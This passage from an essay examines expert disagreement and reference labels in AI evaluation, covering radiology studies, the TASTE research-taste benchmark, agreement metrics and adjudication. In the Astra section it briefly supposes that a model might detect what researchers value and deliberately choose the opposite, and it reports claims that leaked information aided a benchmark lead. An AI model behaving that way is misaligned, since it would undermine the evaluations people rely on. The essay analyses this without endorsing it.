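Premise 1 is false for tumours and, if Hart is right, for courts. It is more plausible when, for example, the question is whether a post is offensive by a community's standards and the experts are experienced members of that community. But even if we grant the premise in that case, the conclusion requires a further assumption.

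If premise 1 means that the experts' collective judgement fixes the answer, a single expert can still be wrong. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) describes a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images. None agreed with the majority on more than 89 percent of the images. If the majority were right by definition, every radiologist would have been wrong on at least 11 percent.

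Premise 1 could instead mean that any qualified expert's judgement is right. The conclusion then follows, but when one expert says yes and another says no, both are right, and "right" means only "right according to the person who answered". Every expert scores 100 percent, so the scores can't help a system decide whom to ask.

Naming a single authority avoids contradictions between experts, but a single expert can still contradict herself. Suppose a hospital makes one radiologist the final authority on a severity grade. In January she grades a film "mild", and in March, not recognising it, she grades it "moderate". Both grades can't be right. We could say that her latest answer is always correct, but that would be scorer's discretion. If the right grade is the one she would give after careful thought, each actual reading is only evidence of that grade, and she can be wrong by her own standard.

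Premise 2 raises the question of who counts as qualified. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, gives the example of texts simplified for people with intellectual disabilities. Despite their credentials, academic and clinical experts frequently overestimate how much these readers understand, which is a fact about the readers rather than the experts.

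### Keeping disagreement

Some researchers, unsure whose judgement should count, no longer always reduce a set of labels to a single label. Cabitza and colleagues call this approach perspectivism. In its weak form, researchers collect labels from many people but may still combine them into one by discussion or vote. In its strong form, they keep all the labels while training and testing the model.

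They argue that a majority label can represent hardly anyone's view, as with the 13 radiologists, and that the majority may be wrong on questions so hard that only a few people understand them. Disagreement also shows which cases are borderline, and a majority vote discards that information. They concede that their approach needs more labellers, fits poorly with standard learning methods, and makes models harder to test because there is no single answer to score against.

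An example from Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* shows how odd a combined label can be. The GoEmotions dataset contains 58,000 Reddit comments that people tagged with emotions. One comment reads "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five people tagged it, each with a different set of emotions. The dataset kept only emotions that at least two people had chosen, so the comment's sole label is "approval", which only two of the five had chosen.

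A language model trained on these combined labels matched them better than 87 percent of the human taggers did, so a deferral system relying on that result would seldom consult people. But Kucharski argues that the model had at best learned the researchers' rule for combining opinions. The person who wrote the comment presumably felt something specific, which neither the model nor the taggers could observe directly.

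Munir and colleagues make the more political argument that majority voting silences minorities, particularly on subjects such as toxicity, where the people a post attacks may understand it best. They cite evidence that annotators are more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group. They also cite a study in which researchers simulated juries and found that changing a jury's composition altered 14 percent of decisions about whether a comment was toxic.

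This is good evidence that the choice of labellers matters for toxicity, but not that labels in general lack a truth behind them. One of the review's own medical examples suggests that some labels do have one. Models have used hospital logos on images as clues to a diagnosis, but a logo isn't part of the patient's disease, so a model that relies on it is making a mistake rather than expressing a different perspective.

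The main objection to perspectivism is that someone still has to make a single decision. A moderator must leave a post up or take it down, and a doctor must order a biopsy or not. Fleisig and colleagues are sympathetic to perspectivism, but they note that models typically give a single output and that most perspectivist papers still score that output against a combined label.

Some minority labels are also simply mistakes. Fleisig and colleagues point out that a painting of a bird might reasonably be labelled "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". They suggest checking whether labellers give an item the same label when they see it again, or testing them on items with an undisputed answer. Such checks can expose carelessness without penalising people for unusual opinions, though they miss repeated mistakes. Cabitza and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem, and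 ask when it is possible at all.

Having to make a decision doesn't always justify voting on the diagnosis first. In the case with six dermatologists, haemangioma won, but melanoma received 27 percent of the points. If missing a melanoma is 20 times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy, a biopsy is worthwhile whenever the chance of melanoma exceeds 1/21, or about 5 percent. A share of points is not a measured probability, but it would have to overstate the risk more than fivefold for skipping the biopsy to make sense. A doctor who saw only the winning label, haemangioma, would have no reason to order one.

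### What it means for the expert to be right

"The expert is right" can therefore mean several things, and each allows for a different kind of error.

| What fixes the answer | "The expert is right" means | How the expert can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the case | The label matches the fact | By a slip, or through missing information |
| The evidence available | The label is the one the evidence best supports | By misreading the evidence, even if the label happens to match the fact |
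| A convention | The label follows from applying the convention correctly to the facts | By misapplying the convention or getting the facts wrong |
| A group's judgement | The label matches what the group would conclude | By departing from the group |
| The expert's own considered judgement | The label matches what the expert would say after careful thought | By a slip |
| The expert's word alone | Only that the expert gave this label | Not at all |

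A final authority can belong in any of these rows, because finality settles which answer stands and not what makes it right.

A preference between two research proposals could also fit several rows. If an experienced researcher prefers proposal A to proposal B, "the researcher is right" might mean that A would have produced better results, that A was the better bet given what the proposals contained, or that most experienced researchers would also choose A. The labels in TASTE, the benchmark of paired proposals, record researchers' preferences, so they can directly test only the third meaning.

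## What agreement between experts shows about their accuracy

A score on TASTE measures agreement with researchers, just as a score against radiologists' majority vote measures agreement with radiologists. A low score is therefore hard to interpret. A radiologist who matches the vote on 60 percent of films may be bad at reading them, or may be reading films on which good radiologists split three to two.

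### Experts as coin tosses

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, describe the second possibility with a biased coin. Suppose five radiologists have labelled a film, and let p be the share of them who chose the majority label. If three wrote "effusion" and two wrote "no effusion", p is 0.6. The model assumes that a sixth radiologist with similar training will choose the majority label with the same probability, like a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. Over many films with the same p,

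expected score = p

Elangovan and colleagues call this score accuracy, but it measures agreement with the majority label. The formula has no term for the sixth radiologist's skill. The same radiologist could be tested on two sets of 100 films, one where p, the chance of matching the majority label on each film, is 0.6 and one where it is 0.9. The chance of scoring 80 percent or more would be about 1 in 60,000 on the first set and 99 percent on the second.

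Medical benchmarks often report F1 instead, because a reader who never reports a rare disease can match most of the labels without finding a single case. F1 combines recall, the share of the positive films that the reader finds, with precision, the share of the reader's positive answers that the reference label confirms. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a share m of the films is positive according to the majority, the coin-toss model gives

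expected F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

With p = 0.9 and m = 0.1, a reader of 100 films finds 9 of the 10 positive ones but also flags 9 of the 90 negative ones, so recall is 0.9, precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.64. The same reader's F1 would be 0.90 if half the films were positive and 0.15 if one in a hundred were.

The weak point is the estimate of p. With five votes on a yes/no question, the majority's share can't be lower than 60 percent. If five people labelled films by tossing fair coins, the majority's share would average 69 percent, yet a sixth toss would match the majority only half the time. Elangovan and colleagues note that the observed share gets closer to the true probability as more people label each film, and assume that it is close enough.

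The coin-toss model also assumes that radiologists disagree because some films are harder than others. If all films were instead equally hard and every radiologist were right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors, unanimous films would be no easier for a sixth radiologist than any others. The sixth would match the label on 80 percent of unanimous films and 68 percent of films with a three-two split, while the coin-toss model predicts 100 and 60 percent.

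### Radiologists and models on CheXpert

CheXpert's test set can show which prediction is closer, because five radiologists set its labels and three others can be scored against them. Elangovan and colleagues compared those three with four general-purpose models that accept images, all since replaced by newer ones: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.1. For each of nine findings, they asked each model whether the patient had it.

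On average, the three radiologists matched the label on 95 percent of unanimous films and 63 percent of films with a three-two split. These figures are much closer to the coin-toss model, so radiologists do agree more readily on some films than on others.

The results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, show how much the comparison between people and models depends on the level of agreement.

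| Radiologists who chose the majority label | Films | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3's F1 | GPT-5.1's F1 | Radiologists' agreement | Gemini 3's agreement | GPT-5.1's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| All films | 500 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 93% | 72% | 72% |

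The radiologists lead by 22 F1 points on films with unanimous labels, but their F1 falls to 0.72 on the most contested films, where both models overtake them. Elangovan and colleagues take this as a sign that contested films can't be used to distinguish strong readers from weak ones.

The models' lead in F1 is even less impressive because the contested group has only 50 films, and the radiologists still match the label more often than either model does. F1 can rank the models higher because it gives no credit for correctly reporting that a film shows no device. The majority saw a device on 58 percent of these films, so someone who answered "device" every time without looking would get an F1 of 0.73, which is also higher than the radiologists' score.

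F1 can exaggerate a gap in the other direction. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3's F1 is only 0.02 below the radiologists' over all 500 films but 0.35 below on the unanimous ones. Elangovan and colleagues give this as an example of a weakness hidden by the overall score. But only about 6 of the 162 unanimous films are positive, so a few false alarms are enough to lower a model's F1 sharply. In simple agreement, the radiologists lead by 7 points on the unanimous films and 6 points overall, so the overall figure hid very little.

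Contested films can also mislead someone choosing between two models. Gemini 3 did better than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on films where the experts were unanimous, as one would expect, but worse on films where they split three to two.

Another of the paper's comparisons has the same problem as scoring a panel member against the panel. It uses about 200,000 mammograms, each read by two doctors, with a third opinion if they disagreed. There was no outside doctor to score, so Elangovan and colleagues picked one of the existing labels at random as a stand-in. When the two doctors agree, this stand-in automatically scores 100 percent. Its 42-point lead over the AI on those mammograms shows that the AI often differed from the doctors, but doesn't show how well another doctor would have done.

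### Reporting results by level of agreement

Elangovan and colleagues recommend that, unless the experts' own scores are high, researchers report results separately for each level of agreement, along with the number of cases, the share of positives and the number of people who labelled each case. For yes/no questions, they would not judge a model by an overall score alone if that score is below 80 percent. Reporting by level of agreement requires several labels per case, which they regard as almost mandatory when experts score badly. If another expert settles a disagreement, they count that decision as one more opinion, because a different expert might have decided otherwise.

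For support devices, deferring to a radiologist instead of using Gemini 3 gains 21 points overall. The gain is 26 points on unanimous films, 13 on four-one splits and 5 on three-two splits. Training a rejector on these scores would teach it to treat radiologists as least helpful on the films that divide them. They might be, but those films also have the least reliable labels, and unreliable labels make good and bad readers score similarly.

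Unanimous labels can be wrong. Early pneumonia may not show on an X-ray, so five radiologists can all miss it, and a sixth who also misses it will be scored as correct. Reporting accuracy by level of agreement can't reveal this kind of error, because experts who make the same mistake agree with each other.

Low agreement between experts doesn't limit how well a model can score. A model could learn what the majority tends to say and in principle match it on every three-two split, while each radiologist matches it on about 60 percent of them. The language model that matched GoEmotions' combined labels better than most human taggers may have done something similar. Elangovan and colleagues write that at p = 0.6 any classifier should score about 60 percent, and that a model may beat the experts there by chance, but the coin-toss model describes someone who answers like one more member of the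 panel.

### One researcher's preference as the label

Agreement was a bigger problem for Baig and colleagues when they built TASTE, because at first the researchers they recruited hardly agreed. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the proposals they judged. It first inferred the questions that might have prompted 93 proposals by human researchers, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. After filtering, and with some questions added by hand, there were 45 questions with three proposals each.

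Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals. Four of them read each set of three proposals, gave each an overall score from 1 to 5, and rated their confidence in their judgement of the set as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

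The label for each pair of proposals is the preference of a single researcher, whom Baig and colleagues call the anchor rater. A pair qualifies if, after discussion, the anchor rater reports strong confidence about both proposals and scores them at least two points apart. The two proposals can come from different questions. Each proposal can appear in at most ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166. This limit left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals.

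Baig and colleagues compared a preference with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair to see whether it was more than one person's opinion. The rates of agreement below are for proposals that answered the same question.

| Anchor rater's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

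Baig and colleagues report that discussion and the confidence filter together raised agreement from 53 to 68 percent, where chance would give 50 percent. This compares all preferences before discussion with only the strongly held ones afterwards. With discussion alone, researchers' overall agreement with people outside the conversation fell slightly. Among strongly held preferences, agreement rose by 9 points, but with only 76 comparisons before and 65 after, that could easily be luck. Perhaps talking to a colleague mainly taught researchers when to be confident.

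Requiring a two-point difference in scores had a larger effect. It raised agreement on strongly held preferences from 68 to 83 percent for proposals that answered the same question, though on fewer than 20 comparisons, and from 64 to 79 percent for proposals that answered different questions.

Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and had a language model classify the reasons for disagreement. In 17 percent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one didn't know of relevant earlier work. A conversation can fix both. Another 23 percent came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, which only an experiment could settle. In 21 percent the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and there may be no right way to weigh them.

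### What the 17-point gap measures

The best model, Fable 5, scored 60 percent, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. The human estimate uses researchers who neither supplied the label nor discussed the proposals with the person who did, so it isn't inflated by scoring people against their own votes.

The estimate is still rough. When two proposals answered different questions, often no outside researcher had read both. Baig and colleagues therefore picked one outside researcher's score at random for each proposal and counted the proposal with the higher score as preferred. They excluded ties, which left 85 pairs. They think this method slightly understates human agreement, because one person's 4 may be another's 3. When the same outside researcher had scored both proposals, they found 83 percent agreement, but only 50 of the 92 pairs allowed that comparison.

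With so few pairs, chance alone could move the 17-point gap by about 14 points in either direction, even if every pair were independent. The pairs are not independent, because some proposals appear in as many as ten of them. The researchers probably matched the anchor raters better than Fable 5 did, but the margin could be small.

The researchers had also discussed the proposals with a colleague and revised their scores, while the models worked alone. The closest human equivalent of a model's score would be a researcher's initial score, and agreement between initial scores was close to chance before filtering. Instead of discussing the proposals, a model can reason for longer, which raised Fable 5's score from 48 percent at its lowest effort setting to 60 percent at its highest.

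Part of the gap also comes from the models not always following the rubric. It told both researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question it came from, but the models often judged by that anyway when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs from different questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. So TASTE partly tests whether a model can follow an instruction to ignore something.

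Choosing pairs by agreement also affects the gap. Baig and colleagues chose their filters partly because these raised agreement among the same ten researchers, so a new group might agree with the final labels less than 77 percent of the time. There is still a good reason to choose pairs this way. If two researchers agree no more often than chance, we can't use their preferences to tell whether a model has good judgement, and Elangovan and colleagues' results suggest looking where agreement is high.

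The filters also favour people over models, because they keep the pairs people found clear. Suppose all the experts find the same half of the pairs clear, and they are right on 90 percent of that half and guess on the rest. Suppose a model is also right on 90 percent of the pairs it finds clear and guesses on the rest, but its clear half is unrelated to the experts' half. The experts and the model are each right 70 percent of the time overall. On the pairs the experts find clear, the experts are right 90 percent of the time and the model is still right only 70 percent. Selecting those pairs creates a 20-point gap between equally good judges, and selecting the pairs the model finds clear would reverse it.

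Nobody has shown that this explains the gap in TASTE, but a research group still couldn't safely treat the 17 points as the advantage of deferring to experts on proposals in general. Most of the preferences that Baig and colleagues collected did not pass the filters, and on the unfiltered preferences, researchers predicted each other's choices no better than chance.

### Newer models at or below chance

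In November 2026, Sarah Wang ran TASTE again with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, LessWrong).

Astra, an OpenAI model, may have poor judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes it as very intelligent but unwise, and as bad at working out what a user wants. But a model with no judgement should score about 50 percent. A score reliably below that would mean that the model detects something that matters to researchers and chooses the opposite, as Fable 5 seems to have done on the 18 pairs from the same question. If so, hiding the question might raise Astra's score.

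Luck could also explain the result. Guessing by coin flip would score between about 40 and 60 percent on 92 independent pairs 19 times out of 20, and the range is wider when pairs overlap.

The model could also be right and the researchers wrong, which TASTE cannot detect. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scores research taste by results instead. A model designs a series of experiments on a fixed research problem, a separate coding agent runs them, and the score depends on how much computing the model needs to match the best human attempt. Sherburn tested 20 models, and the best needed less than half as much computing as the expert. Mowshowitz reports that Astra has since taken the lead on this benchmark, but adds that it has drawn serious criticism and that leaked information may have helped Astra.

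Even if Astra's lead is real, it doesn't show that Astra was right about the proposals in TASTE, because designing experiments for a given problem is a different task from deciding which problem deserves the effort. A real lead would, however, make a low score on TASTE weaker evidence of poor research ability in general. To find out whose preferences were better, someone would have to carry out both proposals in a fair number of the pairs.

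### Scoring expert and model against the same colleagues

When other experts' opinions are the only reference, researchers can still compare an expert and a model fairly by scoring both against the same people. The discrepancy ratio, introduced in 2020, does this without a majority label. It divides the average disagreement between the model and the experts by the average disagreement between pairs of experts. A ratio below 1 means the model is closer to the experts than they are to each other.

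In the earlier example with Anna and her colleagues, each expert is right 80 percent of the time, the model is right 82 percent of the time, and all errors are independent. Two experts disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent of cases. The model disagrees with an expert on 0.82 × 0.2 + 0.18 × 0.8 = 30.8 percent. The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.96, which correctly puts the model slightly ahead. Scoring Anna against a panel that included her put her 8.7 points ahead of the model.

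The ratio's inventors applied it to two medical-imaging tasks and concluded that their models outperformed even the best human experts. This conclusion calls for caution because a model can get a low ratio by predicting the majority label. If five radiologists split three to two on a film, 6 of the 10 possible pairs disagree. A model that gives the majority label disagrees with only 2 of the 5 radiologists, so its ratio is 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67, whether or not the majority is right.

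The ratio also can't make labels reliable when experts agree no more often than they would by chance. Across all levels of confidence, the TASTE researchers disagreed with outside colleagues 51 percent of the time after discussion, slightly more than the 50 percent expected from coin flips.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) designed the alternative annotator test for a decision close to deferral, whether a language model may replace human labellers. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same items, and works as follows:

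1. Set one person aside, and compare that person's label and the model's label for each item with the labels of everyone else.
2. Credit whichever of the two matches the others better, or both if they tie.
3. Work out the share of items on which the model earned credit and the share on which the person did. Test statistically whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε.
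4. Repeat this for every person. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance accounts for a model being cheaper than a person, much like the fee c(x) in the deferral rule. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, whose time costs the most. A model can therefore pass while matching the other annotators somewhat less often than the expert does, so a pass shows that the model is good enough given its lower cost but doesn't show that it is the better judge.

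The test gives Anna and the model different credit only when they disagree and her two colleagues agree. The model matches the colleagues better on 11.1 percent of cases and Anna does on 9.9 percent, so this test also correctly favors the model. But this again depends on errors being independent. Suppose two of three radiologists habitually mistake a fold of skin for the edge of a collapsed lung, and a model has learned the same habit from their old reports. When the test scores the model and the third radiologist, who can tell the two apart, against the other two radiologists, the model gets the credit on every such film and the third radiologist gets none.

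## What panels and adjudication add

If the three radiologists discussed a film with a skin fold on it, the third could point out the fold and the other two might change their minds. Medical researchers use the term adjudication for settling a disagreement between labels by discussion or by asking another expert. How much it helps depends on why the experts disagreed and which cases are reviewed.

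### From several opinions to one label

Each of the common ways to produce a reference label removes some errors and leaves others.

| Source of the reference label | Errors it can remove | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One senior reader | Errors of inexperience | The reader's own slips and habits |
| Majority vote | Slips and habits of a single reader | Mistakes that most of the readers make |
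| Two readers, and a third if they differ | Slips and habits of one of the first two | Mistakes that the first two both make |
| Discussion until agreement | Overlooked details, confusion over definitions | Errors common to the profession, limits of the image |
| Separate panel with more information | Errors due to the limits of the image | Misreadings of the extra information |

Voting works less well when a finding is easy to overlook. Suppose each of three radiologists independently spots 60 percent of rib fractures. A majority vote then finds 64.8 percent, hardly better than a single reader. If each spotted only 40 percent, the vote would find 35.2 percent, which is worse. If one report were enough to count a fracture as present, the panel would find 93.6 percent in the first case, but it would also raise more false alarms. If each reader wrongly reported a fracture on 5 percent of healthy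 films, the panel would do so on 14 percent. Statistical methods can instead give better readers more weight, but they must first estimate which readers are better.

Asking a third reader only about disputes saves time. In *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images*, graders at local clinics and at reading centres in India judged the same eye photographs, and a senior consultant decided the cases on which they disagreed. On a yes/no question, this method gives the same label as a vote of all three, provided the third reader doesn't know the earlier answers. A more skilled third reader improves the disputed labels but never sees the cases on which the first two made the same mistake.

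Discussion can overturn a majority, but it can't add information missing from the image. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues asked eye specialists to label swelling at the centre of the retina from ordinary photographs. Diagnosing this swelling properly generally takes a stereoscopic image or a scan, so the specialists looked for fatty deposits as a sign of it. A panel with scans could correct errors that every reader of the photographs would make.

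### Whether a second panel would agree

Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, tested how often a second panel would produce the same labels. They used 1,100 chest X-rays from five hospitals in India, deliberately including many abnormal films. Three radiologists from each of two separate groups read each film for six findings. The three in each group then discussed their disagreements anonymously on a website for up to two rounds, and a majority vote settled any that remained.

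The table shows agreement between the two groups as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Finding | One reader from each group | Majority vote | Present if any reader reports it | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity (a hazy patch in the lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
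| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Voting raised agreement on every finding. Discussion then raised it much further for fractures and fluid, added little or nothing for three other findings, and slightly lowered it for nodules. For fractures, the any-reader rule did as well as discussion. Radiologists had mostly overlooked the fractures, and once a colleague pointed one out, the others generally accepted it.

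Fluid in the lungs raises a different problem, since radiologists may see the same faint markings and disagree about whether they amount to disease. Duggan and colleagues recommend clear definitions and discussion for such findings. Sometimes a measurement settles the disagreement. In one case, two of three radiologists called a heart normal until the third measured its width against the chest's and convinced them otherwise.

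The radiologists settled 88 percent of disagreements within two rounds, but agreement within a panel doesn't guarantee that another panel would agree. The two panels reached opposite answers after discussing one film with a possible collapsed lung. On five of the six findings, the second panel also reported 25 to 66 more positive films than the first after discussion, perhaps because each panel had settled on its own threshold. In TASTE, too, discussion alone did not raise researchers' agreement with people who hadn't taken part in it.

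Two panels can agree perfectly and still be wrong, because both can miss a nodule too small to show on an X-ray. Duggan and colleagues had no CT scans to check against, so their figures measure only reproducibility.

Discussion probably made some of the labels more accurate as well. When a radiologist points to a fracture and two colleagues who had missed it now see it, the rib is most likely broken. Outside medicine, *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) found that discussion can make crowd workers more accurate at classifying texts. But the gain in accuracy need not match the gain in agreement.

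### How adjudicated labels changed the scores

Krause and colleagues studied diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that doctors grade on a five-step scale from none to proliferative. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 usable photographs separately, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. The consensus grade differed from the initial majority vote on 113 photographs and was more severe on 97 of them.

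In their first readings, the three specialists individually caught only 74 to 82 percent of the moderate or worse disease identified by the consensus. Their majority vote caught 88 percent. Three general ophthalmologists who took no part in the discussion caught 75 to 76 percent individually and 84 percent by majority vote. All six readers raised few false alarms. Two of the three specialists did no better than the ophthalmologists, even though they were scored against labels they had helped write.

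A specialist then reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' vote differed from the consensus. The most common reasons were missed microaneurysms (36 percent), which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, and disputes over whether a mark was disease or an artefact (20 percent). Dust on a lens can leave a similar spot on many photographs, so a reader who mistakes the spot for disease will repeat the error.

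The improvement from an older model to a newer one also looked larger when measured against the specialists' consensus than against their vote. Krause and colleagues scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one. For moderate or worse disease, the older model scored 0.952 against the vote and 0.942 against the consensus, while the improved model scored 0.986 against both.

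The contrast was larger for mild disease. Giving the model higher-resolution images raised its score by only about 0.01 against the vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus. Presumably the voted labels left out many of the tiny lesions that sharper images reveal, so finding them did little to raise the model's score. A deferral system trained on those labels would have counted some of these detections as errors and underestimated the model.

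Some of the change may come from a stricter standard. During the discussions, the specialists refined the boundaries between grades, and afterwards each said they had been more precise than everyday practice requires. The improved model may have benefited from this, because its developers chose its settings using 3,737 other photographs that specialists had adjudicated in the same way.

Agreeing on a standard is still useful. Some specialists had been counting fatty deposits up to two disc diameters from the centre of the retina, although the protocol's limit was one (the disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye). Discussion exposed the confusion, which a vote could have left in the labels. Joslyn and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in the veterinary study they criticise, where clinically insignificant abnormalities counted as abnormal. Radiologists commonly leave these out of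 their reports, so they appeared to miss them.

Different panels can grade eye photographs very similarly. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019), five panels of three specialists adjudicated the same 499 images. Four panels worked online and one met face to face. The online panels' grades agreed with the face-to-face panel's grades at kappas of 0.92 to 0.96, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Such figures are high partly because some images are easy to grade. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues, 2020), three specialists agreed on 329 of 499 images before any discussion.

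The 2020 study also used the specialists' discussions to train less specialised eye professionals. For one of four diseases, those who read the discussions did better on new images than those who were only told which answers they had got wrong. But their answers were scored against labels from the same specialists. If the specialists shared a mistake, the trainees could have learned it from the discussions.

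### Disagreements that survive discussion

Sleep staging produces many disagreements that discussion doesn't settle. A technologist divides a night's recording of brain waves and other signals into 30-second windows and assigns each to one of five stages, such as REM sleep. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) divided 36 experts into twelve panels of three and gave each panel one patient's recording. Panel members disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 windows. After three rounds of online adjudication, they still disagreed on 1,667, or 37 percent of the disputed windows.

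Experts had to cite a rule from the scoring guidelines and state how far the evidence met it, which made it possible to see where discussions stalled. The strongest predictor of an unresolved dispute was that some members cited slow-wave activity, a mark of deep sleep, and others didn't. Panels whose members differed in experience also left more disputes unresolved. Some disputes may have remained only because each expert had one turn, so the first could not answer the other two.

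An earlier study, *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling* by Schaekermann, Law and colleagues, had a very different outcome. Three sleep technologists met in person to discuss 30 disputed windows, with no time limit and the option to declare a case irresolvable. They agreed on all 30. The agreed labels matched their earlier majority vote only moderately (kappa 0.54) and one technologist's original labels no better than chance (kappa 0.02).

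That technologist may have been wrong more often on these windows, or may have been less persuasive. The second explanation is plausible because in the 2019 study's trial sessions, held in person and by video, discussion sometimes favoured the most dominant expert or the one who seemed most experienced. The researchers therefore hid the experts' identities online. An unresolved dispute can be more informative than a consensus reached because one expert gave in to pressure from the other two.

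Some windows may also have no single right stage. The sleep researchers point out that the brain can take minutes to move between stages, and that different regions can be in different stages at once. Forcing such a window into one category creates disagreement that more careful reading can't remove.

### Adjudicating only the disputes between expert and model

Full adjudication takes several experts' time for every case. A quicker method accepts the answer when the expert and the model agree, and sends only their disagreements to an adjudicator. Researchers have used versions of it for years. *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography* (2011) describes sending cases to arbitration when English screening staff and software disagreed.

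Suppose an expert and a model answer a yes/no question about 1,000 cases. Each is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Expert | Model | Cases | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 640 | No review, and both count as right |
| right | wrong | 160 | The adjudicator decides |
| wrong | right | 160 | The adjudicator decides |
| wrong | wrong | 40 | No review, and both count as right |

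A perfect adjudicator decides 160 disputes for the expert and 160 for the model. Each then scores 640 + 40 + 160 = 840, or 84 percent, because nobody reviews the 40 cases on which both are wrong. With a perfect adjudicator, each score exceeds the true accuracy by exactly the share of joint errors. If the expert and the model were each still 80 percent accurate but were both wrong on 100 cases, each would score 90 percent, though the deferral advantage would still be correct.

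A biased adjudicator also distorts the comparison. The expert and the model are each actually right in half of the 320 disputes. If the adjudicator sides with the expert in 70 percent of them, the expert wins 224 and the model 96, which gives the expert a score of 90.4 percent and the model 77.6 percent. A rejector trained on these labels would defer every case if the penalty for deferring were below 12.8 points, although the expert is no better than the model.

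Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, used this method to compare an AI product with radiologists' reports on pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. On CT scans of 3,316 patients, the AI and the report differed in 95 cases. Two doctors reviewed these separately, and a third decided when they disagreed. The AI found 96.8 percent of the embolisms in the resulting labels, while the radiologists had reported 91.6 percent.

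The reviewers could see both the report and the AI's output. They confirmed 60 of the 62 embolisms that only the AI had reported, compared with 23 of the 32 that only the radiologist had reported. The published counts leave one disputed case unaccounted for. The AI may have been right more often, or seeing where it suspected a clot might have persuaded a reviewer that one was there. Of the 60, 46 were in very small branches of the arteries, where readers often disagree. The study design can't separate these explanations.

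Nobody rechecked the 3,221 scans on which the AI and the report agreed. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that joint errors would not have affected the comparison. Such errors would not change which of the two detected more embolisms, but embolisms that both missed would make both detection rates too high. If their misses were independent, we would expect only about two such patients (60 × 23 / 633, where 633 is the number of embolisms both reported). The true number could be higher because both mostly missed clots in the same kind of small branch.

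### Blinding the adjudicator

Hiding which answer came from the expert and which from the model removes one reason for an adjudicator to favour either. The adjudicator could read each scan without seeing either answer, or see both suspected spots marked in the same way. Mixing in a random sample of the cases on which the expert and model agreed would also hide which cases are in dispute. In the example with 1,000 cases, the adjudicator would find errors in about 6 percent of that sample, which gives an estimate of the joint errors missed by reviewing only the disputed cases.

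Blinding has a drawback if it also hides the reasons for an answer. A radiologist who missed a fracture may find it after reading another reader's comment, such as "second rib, right side", but would otherwise miss it again. Duggan and colleagues avoided this problem by showing readers one another's comments without names.

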